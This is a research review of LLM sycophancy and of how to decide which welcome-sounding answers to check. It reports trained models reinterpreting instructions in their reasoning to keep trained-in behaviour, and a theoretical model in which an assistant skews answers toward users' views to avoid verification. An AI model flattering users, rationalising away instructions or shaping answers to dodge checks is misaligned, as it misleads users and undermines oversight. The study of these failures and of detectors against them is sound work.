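The reversals follow largely from how the researchers grouped the chains. They called a chain corrected if the model's direct answer was sycophantic and its answer after reasoning was not, so the lean in such a chain almost had to start toward the suggested answer and end away from it. The growing lean in persistently sycophantic chains is better evidence that sycophancy develops during the reasoning. But even before the models wrote anything, the final layer leaned toward the suggested answer, which fits the findings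 of Mirtaheri and Belkin.

Both findings can be true if the model's initial state makes an outcome likely but not certain. In the checkout example, the activations might encode that the evidence is ambiguous and that the user has a strong preference, and a probe could predict a favorable verdict from that. The chain might still begin with a fair calculation, drift toward that verdict over several steps, and occasionally reach a different one. An AUC of 65 to 82% is far enough from perfect to allow many exceptions.

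A probe predicts the model's eventual answer, while the tuned lens reads the answer the model ranks highest at that moment. A model could rank one option highest while its activations already contain signs that it will end with another. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't know which features their probes use, or whether those features cause the model to switch answers.

Both teams generated only one chain of reasoning for each prompt, so they couldn't see how much the outcome varied. An experimenter could instead sample 100 chains from the same hinted prompt. If all 100 ended with the hinted answer, the prompt would have effectively fixed the outcome. If 60 did, compared with 10 without the hint, the hint would have changed the odds, and the reasoning in each chain would have determined its answer. Repeating the experiment with opposite hopes in place of hints would show whether better reasoning could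 correct the answer.

### Instructions that conflict with training

A developer who finds that a model flatters its users might instruct it to stop. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested what happens to written reasoning when instructions conflict with earlier training. They did not train for flattery, but used reinforcement learning to give copies of Llama 3 8B other tendencies. One copy complied with harmful requests, and each of the others preferred safe options, risky options, immediate rewards or delayed rewards.

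In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 replies to every training prompt and learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Afterwards, Howe and Carroll gave the model new questions and a list of principles that called for the opposite behavior.

As training progressed, the models followed the principles less often, and their reasoning increasingly reinterpreted those principles. One question offered a choice between a path that might lead to hidden treasure or to nothing and a path that guaranteed several useful tools. The model trained to play safe was instructed to maximize the potential payoff, but it chose the guaranteed tools and wrote that the highest potential reward was "the certainty of finding unique mindfulness tools". The model trained to take risks was instructed to minimize them, but it chose the possible treasure and called the risk manageable. Other models that read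 such reasoning caught much of the reinterpretation but missed some and occasionally accepted it.

A model trained to please users might treat "do not flatter the user" the same way. For the checkout page, it could reason that flattery means empty praise, that a 10% improvement is a real figure, and that congratulating the team is therefore honest. The reply would still leave out the uncertainty, even though the model cited the instruction in its reasoning.

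The experiment probably exaggerates this risk, because the prompts in the tasks about risks and rewards invited rationalization. The model first had to say what it wanted to do, then explain how each principle supported that choice. If the choice seemed to conflict with a principle, the model had to explain how the choice actually fulfilled that principle. Howe and Carroll report that reinterpretation still increased, but by less, when the model only had to work through the principles.

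Their training also rewarded a single behavior every time, whereas a commercial assistant's training rewards agreement only some of the time. Howe and Carroll leave open whether a dataset with 5% bad examples would have a similar effect. An instruction may work well against a weaker tendency. To find out, a developer would have to compare the model's answers to users with opposite hopes, because written reasoning that cites the instruction may still end with the answer the user wanted.

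## When a welcome conclusion deserves more checking than an unwelcome one

Suppose an assistant that leans toward welcome conclusions tells the team that the new checkout page won. The team should trust this verdict less than it would trust the same verdict from an impartial analyst. The argument for checking welcome conclusions harder than unwelcome ones has four steps:

1. The model leans toward welcome conclusions, so it affirms some false claims because the user hopes they are true.
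2. A welcome conclusion from this model is therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusion from a model without the lean.
3. Checking takes time and money, and checks can be wrong.
4. Checks should therefore go where errors are likelier, which means to the welcome conclusions.

A developer would have to measure any such lean for each model and type of question, because assigned beliefs swayed Sonnet 4.6 but not newer models in the immigration experiments.

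### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Users ask a model about 1,000 claims they hope are true, and 300 of them are. The model answers "yes" to 95% of the true claims. It also answers "yes" to 10% of the false claims if it has no bias toward the answer users hope for, and to 40% if it does.

Someone then checks every "yes" with a test that rejects 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If the test rejects a claim, the answer becomes "no". The table shows the average results.

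| | Without a lean | With a lean |
|---|---|---|
| True claims affirmed | 285 | 285 |
| False claims affirmed | 70 | 280 |
| Share of "yes" answers that are right | 80% | 50% |
| Total errors before checking | 85 | 295 |
| False claims affirmed after checking | 7 | 28 |
| True claims denied after checking | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Total errors after checking | 50.5 | 71.5 |

Every 100 checks remove about 40 errors when the model is biased, compared with about 10 when it isn't. In both cases, most of the remaining errors are true claims that the model or the test wrongly rejected.

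The model with the lean also gives 435 "no" answers, of which only 15 are wrong. If the same test could overturn these answers too, it would correct 13.5 of those errors but add 42 new ones by accepting false claims. Checking every answer would leave 100 errors in total, compared with 71.5 if only the welcome ones were checked.

This result depends on how many of the claims are true. If 700 of the 1,000 were true, the model with the lean would be wrong in 15% of its "yes" answers and 16% of its "no" answers. A lean makes a "yes" weaker evidence, but doesn't guarantee that a "yes" is more likely to be wrong than a "no". The fourth step of the argument therefore depends on how often users' hopes come true, as well as on the model.

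### When extra checking does harm

A developer might train the lean away but leave the extra checks in place. In the example, the test would still reduce errors from 85 to 50.5, because it is fairly accurate. A weaker test, which rejects 70% of false claims and 30% of true ones, would cut errors from 295 to 184.5 if the lean remained. Without the lean, it would raise them from 85 to 121.5, because it would reject more true claims than false ones.

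Even when the check is good, people with an outdated view of the model will misjudge how confident to be in the result. Someone who still treats a "yes" as a coin toss would think that a claim rejected by the original test has a 10% chance of being true, when the correct figure for a model without the lean is 31%. Both figures favor rejecting the claim, but the difference might matter to someone deciding whether to investigate further.

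Another objection is that checking only one side creates a bias of its own. The example partly supports this. With the lean toward welcome conclusions, the model affirms 565 claims before checking and 284.5 afterwards, close to the 300 that are true. Without the lean, the number falls from 355 to 263.5, so the check turns a modest excess of good news into a shortage. In that case the model overcorrects and tells users that some true claims are false because users hoped they were true.

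One-sided checking also leaves errors in unwelcome conclusions undiscovered. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes a 1977 experiment in which Michael Mahoney asked psychologists to review a manuscript about the effects of rewards. The versions had identical methods but different results. The manuscript contained an accidental typographical mistake, and reviewers whose version contradicted their own approach were significantly more likely to notice it. An assistant that looked for mistakes only in good news would have the opposite bias and miss those in bad news. Developers could limit this problem by checking a random sample of unwelcome conclusions, which would also show whether they contain fewer errors than welcome ones.

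A user's hope can also be evidence, as when a mathematician hopes for a lemma that her computer searches support. The example accounts for this because the 30% is the share of true claims among those that users hope for. If users' hopes were better informed, this share would be higher and checking would help less. The original test reduces errors only while fewer than 90% of the "yes" answers are right. This requires fewer than about 79% of the hoped-for claims to be true with the lean, and fewer than about 49% without it. When experts ask about their own field, more than 49% of the claims they hope for might be true, and automatic doubt would then make answers without the lean worse.

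### Unequal standards and biased readings

Unequal scrutiny can follow from the costs of different mistakes, even if the model has no lean. MacCoun uses a formula from decision theory to explain how much evidence someone should require before accepting a claim:

p* = u(FP) / [u(FN) + u(FP)]

Here u(FP) is how bad it is to accept a false claim, u(FN) is how bad it is to reject a true one, and p* is the probability above which the claim should be accepted. If wrongly calling a cancerous lump harmless is 99 times as bad as sending someone with a harmless lump to a doctor, the assistant should call a lump harmless only if it is more than 99% likely to be harmless.

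A welcome conclusion can also need less evidence than an unwelcome one, when wrongly rejecting it would do more harm than wrongly accepting it. For example, a chemist may hope that a cheap compound is worth a second round of tests. If abandoning a useful compound is nine times as bad as running an unnecessary test, a 10% chance that the compound is useful is enough to justify more tests.

MacCoun calls the defensible form of unequal treatment "skeptical processing." Skeptical people interpret the evidence without bias, but may reach a different verdict from others because they started with a different estimate of the claim's probability or require a higher probability before accepting it. MacCoun limits this defense to yes-or-no verdicts. Different standards of proof can't justify different judgments of how strongly the same evidence supports a claim.

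MacCoun discusses a study by Wilson and colleagues in which professional scientists were more willing to publish research on important topics. He considers this arguably reasonable, since missing an important finding could have serious consequences. But the scientists also rated identical methods more favorably when the topic was important. He finds this difficult to justify, because a topic's importance doesn't make a method more reliable.

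In the checkout example, the purchase figures and the assistant's verdict are separate pieces of evidence. The p-value is 0.26 whichever page the team hopes will win, so an assistant is biased if it treats the figures as stronger evidence when the team likes them. But if the assistant tends to announce good news, its good news is weaker evidence, and the team can discount that news accordingly without being biased. The team should be more careful about accepting a welcome verdict, but it should read the figures the same way whatever it hopes.

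### The Bayesian defense of scrutinizing surprises

Some psychologists think that much apparent motivated reasoning is a sensible response to surprising evidence. *Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) explains their argument with the example of a new study claiming that smoking is healthy. One such study shouldn't outweigh decades of research, so a reasonable reader would suspect a mistake and examine the study more closely than one that confirmed the danger.

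In many experiments, people read studies with identical methods and opposite conclusions, and they tend to find more fault with the study they disagree with. Wishful thinking could explain this, but that study is also more surprising to them, because people usually know more evidence for their own position.

Critics have tried to separate the two explanations. Celniker and Ditto asked people to rate the methods of politically contentious studies, either with or without knowing the results. According to Jettinghoff, people rated the same methods as more rigorous when they didn't know the results, which suggests the results biased their judgment. But he points out that a surprising result might also lead a careful reader to suspect an unreported mistake.

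In his own experiments on weak evidence, people were more willing to count anecdotes and the opinions of non-experts as evidence when these supported a conclusion they liked. This behavior is harder to defend on Bayesian grounds, because prior knowledge can make an anecdote's conclusion more believable but doesn't make a single anecdote a better test of a national policy.

The defense gives an assistant a reason to check surprising conclusions, whether or not they are welcome. If only 50 of the 1,000 claims in the worked example were true, a "yes" from the model without a lean would be right only a third of the time. A report that the new checkout page had doubled or halved sales would deserve a close look for the same reason, since faulty tracking is a more likely cause than the page itself. The report of halved sales, though unwelcome, would need more checking than welcome but unsurprising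 news of a small improvement.

People usually expect what they hope for, so when they scrutinize surprising results, they are often scrutinizing bad news. An assistant doesn't have to share the user's expectations. It can use other evidence, such as how past redesigns performed, to estimate how surprising a result is, and consider separately whether the user's hope has made a favorable answer more likely.

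### How uneven checking could encourage flattery

The worked example treats the model's lean as fixed, but how users check a model could change its answers if developers adjust the model in response. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyzes this possibility with a mathematical model of a user and an AI company.

The company advertises how accurate its assistant is, but the assistant may be less accurate on the user's topic. The user can't observe its accuracy directly, so she judges the assistant by its answers and any checks she makes. The company wants her to believe the assistant is as accurate as advertised, and gets no reward when the assistant agrees with her. The company chooses in advance how the assistant will turn its assessments into answers, and the user knows this policy.

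An honest assistant combines the user's starting estimate with the new information it receives:

assessment = starting estimate + β × (new information − starting estimate)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the assistant's information is more precise. Suppose the user expects a redesign to leave sales unchanged, and the new information points to a 10% increase. An assistant with a β of 0.97 would report 9.7%, while one with a β of 0.3 would report 3%. More accurate assistants therefore tend to give answers further from what the user expected.

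A weaker assistant can look better by exaggerating how far its answer is from the user's estimate, rather than by flattering her. If the company advertises a β of 0.97 and the true figure is 0.3, the assistant's best policy without any checking is to multiply that distance by about 1.8, so 3% becomes 5.4%. Random checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. The multiplier falls to 1.19 if the user checks a quarter of answers, and to 1.06 if she checks them all.

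The result changes when the user checks surprising answers more often. Checks tend to hurt the weaker assistant even when it reports honestly, because its answers are usually further from the truth than the advertised assistant's. The company gains by moving answers closer to what the user already thinks, because the user checks those answers less often.

Cheng and Reshidi derive a simple version of the trade-off for an advertised accuracy that is nearly perfect. The company then chooses the answer y that minimizes

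probability of a check at y × [v + (y − t)²]

where y and t are the distances of the answer and the honest assessment from the user's estimate, and v is the assistant's remaining uncertainty. As an invented illustration, suppose the user checks 10% of answers that match her estimate and another 10 percentage points for each unit of distance. If t and v are both 1, the honest answer gives a value of 0.20. The lowest value, about 0.185, comes from an answer only two-thirds of a unit away. The small distortion costs less than the company gains from being checked less often.

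In one numerical example, the chance of a check rises from zero for expected answers to 25% for very surprising ones. The best policy then moves about 85% of the assistant's assessments toward the user's view and exaggerates the rest. If this incentive exists in practice, removing rewards for agreement from training would not eliminate sycophancy.

The result is theoretical, and Cheng and Reshidi don't test whether companies respond to users' checks this way. The assistant in their model also caters to what the user believes rather than what she hopes. A frightened patient who expects cancer would find reassurance surprising and check it, so the model predicts an answer closer to the patient's fear.

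The same reasoning suggests that checking only welcome conclusions carries a risk, although the paper doesn't analyze such a system. If developers reward a model for passing those checks, it could learn to avoid them by giving unwelcome answers. In the checkout example, it might call the result inconclusive even with 50,000 visitors per page. Checking answers when the model is in use doesn't create this incentive unless the results influence later training or the developer's choice of model.

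Checking "yes" and "no" answers to hopeful questions at the same rate would remove the advantage of giving whichever answer is checked less, but it would also use checks on "no" answers that are rarely wrong. A developer may therefore want to check mainly welcome answers when the model is answering users, and both kinds equally when the results will help train the next model.

### Equal standards in OpenAI's Model Spec

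The most basic objection to unequal scrutiny is that an assistant should treat all conclusions alike. A form of this principle appears in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to ignore irrelevant details and apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations" (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user asks the assistant to grade the same proof twice, once with the name Mike and once with Maria, and both students should get the same score.

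A user's hope that a proof is sound has no bearing on whether each step follows, so the assistant should give the proof the same score whether the user hopes it is right or hopes to find a flaw in a rival's work. But if a model tends to overlook gaps when the user hopes the proof is right, it may need to check more carefully in that case to reach the same score.

In the worked example, the model with a lean is right in 50% of its "yes" answers and 97% of its "no" answers before any checking. After someone checks only the "yes" answers, the figures are 90% and 94%, so the two kinds of answer are almost equally reliable. Without a lean, the same check would make "yes" answers more reliable than "no" answers, at 97% compared with 94%, so the case for unequal checking again depends on measuring the lean.

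Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI partly blamed an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the new version, models should be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" or one that privately decides what the user "really" wants. Instead, the model should raise considerations the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them.

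An assistant that checks welcome conclusions more strictly shouldn't announce a winner to please the checkout team, but it also shouldn't withhold a favorable result because it suspects wishful thinking. It can report the improvement and how uncertain it is, and let the team decide whether to launch the page or keep testing.

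## How a system could pick out the answers that need checking

To check welcome conclusions more carefully, a system needs a trigger, which is a rule or detector that decides whether an answer gets extra checking. The trigger must detect both that the user hopes for a particular conclusion and that the answer gives it. If the checkout team hopes that the new page won its test, the trigger should fire when the reply is that the new page won, but not when the reply is that the test was inconclusive.

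A second model can usually tell which side a verdict takes. Comparing a reply with the user's hope is harder when the reply pleases the user by leaving something out, for example by congratulating the team on the 10% improvement without naming a winner. Identifying what the user hopes for is harder still. Four signals could help, but none is enough by itself to establish both what the user hopes for and which side the reply takes.

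### Asking what the user wants to hear

The simplest method is to show a model the user's message and ask which answer the user would like. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, did this in April 2026 with six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They were studying audits that give a model a political questionnaire and place its answers on a left–right scale.

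For 30 survey questions that sharply divide Democrats and Republicans, each model first named the option the asker wanted to hear, then gave its own answer. On a set of 500 questions, the researchers measured whether the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. They repeated both tests with an added sentence in which the asker claimed a political identity. The first column of figures gives the average over the models, and the second gives the range.

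| Asker's stated identity | Model says the asker wants the Democratic option | Model's answers are closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 87% | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 19% | 14–43% |

The models' answers moved in the same direction as their guesses about the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that models infer an asker with a preferred answer even from a plain questionnaire, and that audits partly measure how models accommodate that person. But a model that names the asker's preference just before answering might instead be attributing its own view to the asker. Models could also have taken the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative, and the researchers accept that this probably contributed.

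The 75% in the first row would be a problem for a trigger, because that asker had expressed no hope. The models had to name an option, so a trigger should at least let them reply that the user has no preference. A wrong guess about the user can still be useful, though, because if a model slants its answer toward a hope it has wrongly attributed to the user, that answer also needs checking.

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) compared models' guesses about users with people's judgments. Models scored messages on nine assumptions, such as that the user seeks validation, and three people scored 90 of the same messages. The largest models matched the human scores with an AUC of about 72%, where random guessing gives 50%.

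The models also assumed too readily that users wanted reassurance. When messages sought reassurance indirectly, people expected reassurance or comfort 94% of the time if the message was addressed to another person, but 58% of the time if it was addressed to an AI system. The models scored these messages high for validation-seeking, as if they were addressed to a person.

This signal requires one short call per message. The call should be separate from the answer, because Cheng and colleagues found that stating assumptions first could make a model's reply more sycophantic. The signal also doesn't show whether the hope affected the answer. Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the assumption that a user wanted emotional support and how much the reply validated the user. When *Social Priors* (2026) repeated the procedure with another model, the correlation was 0.31.

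### Rerunning the question

A system can test the hope's influence more directly with the comparison described earlier, rerunning the question with the hope reversed or removed. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn the reversed version into a score. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

S = log₁₀ [P(yes | user leans toward yes) / P(yes | user leans toward no)]

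A score of 0 means the user's leaning had no effect. In the earlier example, the model chose the new page in 60% of runs under one hope and 30% under the other, so S is 0.30. The calculation doesn't require a known correct answer. On moral dilemmas from Reddit, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. However, the users in these tests made assertions rather than expressing hopes.

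Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, came closer to testing hopes. They asked 17 models whether various everyday choices were good or bad, 30 times per choice, and kept the choices that a model judged consistently. They then asked again as a user who preferred the opposite verdict. The share of replies that reversed the model's verdict ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56% for Mistral 7B.

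Jiang and colleagues count every reversal as sycophancy because they say a preference adds no relevant information. That seems too strict for matters of taste, where liking an option is a reason to choose it. The rule suits the checkout test better, since the team's preference has no bearing on which page sold more.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite the user's statement as a neutral question and another model answer it, to remove the user's leaning rather than reverse it. This reduced sycophancy more than having a single model do both steps in one conversation or telling a model not to be sycophantic. A system that reruns a question in neutral form should therefore use a fresh call that never includes the original message.

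The rewrite has to remove the hope and keep the facts. Suppose the team writes that an earlier pilot went well, so it hopes the new page won. If the rewrite also drops the pilot, the answer may change because the model has lost relevant evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often adopt a claim in the prompt even when the user isn't its source, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean the model was trying to please the user.

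A single rerun is also noisy. If a model names the new page as the winner in half of its runs regardless of what the user hopes, a rerun will contradict a favorable first answer half of the time. Such an unstable answer deserves a check, but the contradiction doesn't show that the user's hopes influenced it.

Rerunning a question with the user's hope reversed takes about as much compute as answering it the first time. The rerun doesn't catch errors that the model makes regardless of the hope, or skipped checks that didn't change the verdict. The system must also identify the hope before it can reverse it.

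Jiang and colleagues used their results to train detectors that need less compute and read only the reply. The best had an average AUC of 70%, and performance dropped on models not in the training data. Two small chat models without this training averaged 59% and 54% when they judged the replies. The text of a reply evidently contains only weak signs that a preference reversed the verdict.

### Reading a probe before the answer

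A probe can flag a likely problem before the model writes anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes predicted whether a hint would change a small model's answer with an AUC of 65 to 82%. Cheng and colleagues trained probes to predict the assumption scores from the activations of two Llama models. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the probes separated high scores from low ones with an AUC of 81 to 85%. However, models produced the scores, so the probes would copy those models' tendency to infer a need for reassurance where there is none.

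Reading a probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. But customers of commercial models don't have access to those activations. Training a probe also requires thousands of labeled examples, and developers would probably have to retrain it for each new model. If the probe detects only the user's hope, the system would still have to check afterwards whether the answer matches it.

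*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) proposes reading a probe while the model reasons and restarting the answer with a modified prompt if the probe's confidence passes a threshold. A restart would discard little reasoning, because the sentences that commit a model to agreement tend to come 5 to 15% of the way through. This is the closest published proposal to a check triggered by conclusions the user hopes for, but the probe detects agreement with the user rather than the user's hopes.

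### Low confidence and disagreement

A system can also look for answers that are likely to be wrong, regardless of what the user hopes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), a model answers every question a few times, then uses more of its remaining attempts on the questions where its answers differ. Across five open models, this did better on average than giving every question the same number of attempts. Most of the gain came when the budget was only about four to eight attempts per question.

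A user's stated hope could make a model's answers agree more often across runs, so a system that looks for disagreement could miss errors. For example, a model given the checkout figures without a stated hope might name the new page as the winner in 50 of 100 runs. If the team says it hopes the new page won, the model might name it in 90, even though the evidence is just as weak. The system should therefore measure disagreement on a neutral version of the question.

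Reasoning models have a further problem, which Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, demonstrates. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer. If the wrong answers are 12, 12, 12 and 15, C is 6/12, or 0.5. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, it went from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning made wrong answers rarer, but the remaining ones were harder to detect by looking for disagreement between answers. In the smaller model, a high probability assigned to an answer predicted that it was correct without reasoning, but predicted an error with reasoning.

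*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. According to Althoubi, a standard measure of disagreement detected such errors with an AUC of 46%, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 88% for other errors.

### What selective checking has achieved

No published system appears to use a user's hopes to decide which answers to check. Several systems use other criteria, and their results give some idea of what selective checking could achieve.

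In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a small model to predict when a check would correct an answer from Qwen3-4B. In the check, Qwen3-4B tested its own answer in at least two ways, such as substituting it back into the problem, and changed it only if a test failed. The table shows percentage accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Policy | MATH500 | GSM8K |
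|---|---|---|
| No check | 59.0 | 93.4 |
| Check every answer | 75.5 | 93.4 |
| Check selected answers | 76.3 | 94.5 |
| Longer first attempt, no check | 76.0 | 94.5 |

The selective policy checked 48% of the answers on MATH500 and 3% on GSM8K. It did slightly better than checking everything on MATH500, though the difference could be due to chance. It also changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones, 1.0% compared with 2.2%. On a test of common sense, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3% because it introduced more errors than it fixed.

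A longer first attempt did about as well as selective checking and used fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Many of the original errors occurred because the model ran out of space, which is easy to detect. A trigger based on little more than signs such as answer length and whether the model had finished scored 75.9% on MATH500. These signs probably wouldn't reveal an answer slanted by the user's hopes, since it may be complete and of normal length.

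Cheap and expensive checks can also work together. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study a cheap check that gives each answer a score, w, between 0 and 1. If the score is calibrated, 80% of answers that score 0.8 are right. Counting one expensive check as a cost of 1, the system compares it with

cost of accepting = a(1 − w)

cost of rejecting = b × w

where a and b reflect how bad it is to accept a wrong answer and to reject a right one. With a at 10 and b at 5, the system should accept answers that score above 0.9, reject those below 0.2 and send the rest to the expensive check.

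A model's lean toward welcome conclusions could make this rule accept answers it should check. Suppose that 95% of all answers scoring 0.95 are right, but only 80% of the welcome ones are. Accepting a welcome answer then has an expected loss of 10 × 0.2, or 2, which is twice the loss from checking it. A trigger could make the system use the lower probability for welcome answers. Kiyani and colleagues also give a method that doesn't assume calibration and keeps learning by sending a few random answers to be checked. But it controls the error rate across all answers combined, so it could still let through too many errors among the welcome ones.

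Letting the answering model choose which answers to check looks unpromising. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave reasoning models several questions and one shared budget. The models spent most of their effort on the early questions and largely ignored how many points each question was worth. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that models repeat many unnecessary checks, and that suppressing these checks saved up to 20.3% of tokens at similar accuracy.

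Some checks are fast enough to run on every answer. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes automatic checks, taking 22 to 25 milliseconds each, of the equations in a model's reasoning. For the checkout page, such a check could catch a miscalculated percentage, but not a missing estimate of chance variation.

### What a trigger could save

In this invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 120 are welcome conclusions and 880 are not. Errors make up 30% of the welcome conclusions (36 answers) and 5% of the others (44 answers). A check catches 70% of the errors in the answers it examines.

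| What the system checks | Checks | Errors caught | Errors caught per 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6 |
| Only the welcome conclusions | 120 | 25 | 21.0 |
| Answers flagged by a good trigger | 184 | 23 | 12.6 |
| Answers flagged by a weak trigger | 126 | 11 | 8.8 |

The good trigger flags 80% of the welcome conclusions and wrongly flags 10% of the other answers. Checking only the answers it flags catches about 41% as many errors as checking everything, with 18% of the checks. Nearly half of the flagged answers are not welcome conclusions, because those are much rarer than other answers.

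Published detectors are probably closer to the weak trigger. If the scores of welcome and other answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 72% that wrongly flagged 10% of the other answers would find about 32% of the welcome ones. Finding 80% at the same error rate would take an AUC of about 93%. This is only a rough guide, because most of the figures above are for related tasks, but it suggests that a trigger's accuracy matters a great deal.

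Running the trigger also costs money, because it has to examine all 1,000 answers. A system that chose answers at random would need about 415 checks to catch 23 errors, which is 231 more than the good trigger needs. The trigger therefore saves money only if running it on one answer costs less than about 23% of a check. A probe or a short question could meet that limit. A full rerun couldn't if it cost as much as a check, so a system should rerun only the answers that a cheaper signal has already flagged.

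Even a perfect trigger for selective checking would leave about 55 of the 80 errors in place, mainly among answers that nobody hoped for. Checking everything is better if checks use few resources and seldom spoil a correct answer. But if checking overturned 2% of the correct answers it examined, checking everything would spoil about 18 answers, compared with three for the good trigger.

### Hopes that a trigger could misread

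Users often imply a hope without stating it. *ELEPHANT* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks how to approach a difficult coworker, and so assumes that the coworker is the problem. A search for phrases such as "I hope" would miss questions like this. A model might catch them, since the models Gema and colleagues tested could usually infer a user's political side from indirect evidence.

Hopes can also conflict. In a group chat about the checkout test, the designer may want the new page to win while the engineer who would have to maintain it wants the old one. If the trigger fires whenever an answer favors anyone's hopes, it will flag every clear verdict. That may be acceptable here, because any clear verdict would overstate the evidence. A single user's hopes can be just as hard to infer. In work by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4o assessed the state of mind of someone who asked whether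 it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs. It assigned 50% to annoyance, 30% to a wish for justification and 20% to rebellion against social norms.

Attributing a hope to someone because of their group is a more serious error. Törnberg and Schimmel's models usually described the unidentified asker as a researcher or pollster and placed this person near the political center, at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet they predicted that the same person would want the Democratic option three times out of four. If a trigger relied on such guesses, people who had expressed no preference could get slower or more heavily hedged answers just because of their job or party.

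A system that ignored group identity altogether would miss some answers that need checking. Models in the same study shifted their answers even when the user only claimed to work at a conservative think tank, although by less than when the user claimed to be a Republican. The system could catch these shifts without guessing what the user wants by removing the employer from the message, asking again and checking the answer if it changes. Developers could also test the trigger by changing only the user's described identity and counting how often it prompts a check.

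Some users already hide their hopes. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzed posts and comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some people asked questions without hinting at the answer they preferred, and others pretended to be someone else to see whether the assistant still agreed. More users might hide their hopes if a trigger made hopeful messages slower to answer.

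If nothing in the model's input reveals the user's hope, the hope can't influence the answer, so a trigger that misses it does little harm. A user who pretends to want the opposite result may push the model toward that result, in which case the trigger should flag answers that favor the pretended hope.

The greater risk is that users who remove their hopes from a question also remove useful facts. One Reddit user advised against asking whether bananas are an allergen while mentioning that you felt unwell after eating one, and recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general. The reply may well be more balanced, but the question no longer mentions a possible allergic reaction.

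## Which kinds of checking work

Once a system has identified a conclusion the user would welcome, it needs a check that doesn't repeat the bias behind the answer. The worked example with 1,000 hoped-for claims assumed such a check, which rejected 90% of false claims whatever the user hoped. That left 28 of the 280 false claims the model had affirmed. If the user's hope also biased the check, so that it rejected only 30% of those 280 claims, 196 would remain.

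### Asking a model to review its own answer

In self-critique, a model writes a draft, looks for problems in it, and answers again using its own comments. For the checkout page, the model might find that its draft leaves out chance variation and add it to the second draft. The model usually does all this in one conversation, so both the team's hope and the model's first verdict can influence the review.

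In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this loop on models of the time. Earlier papers had reported large gains, but had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge their own reasoning, and that asking them to look for problems could make them abandon a correct answer.

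Later results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models, including some trained to reason at length. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on questions about a short passage, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. The net effect depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

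The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. On the passage questions, Llama 3.1 70B had a recovery rate of 35% and a harm rate of 5.4%. Revision still lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point, because 89% of its first answers were correct, and so it made 159 correct answers wrong while correcting 122 wrong ones.

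If a model leans toward welcome conclusions, the formula implies that it should revise those in particular, but only if it can recognize errors that the user's hopes encouraged. Zhang's questions did not involve a user's hopes, so the recovery rate for such errors is unknown.

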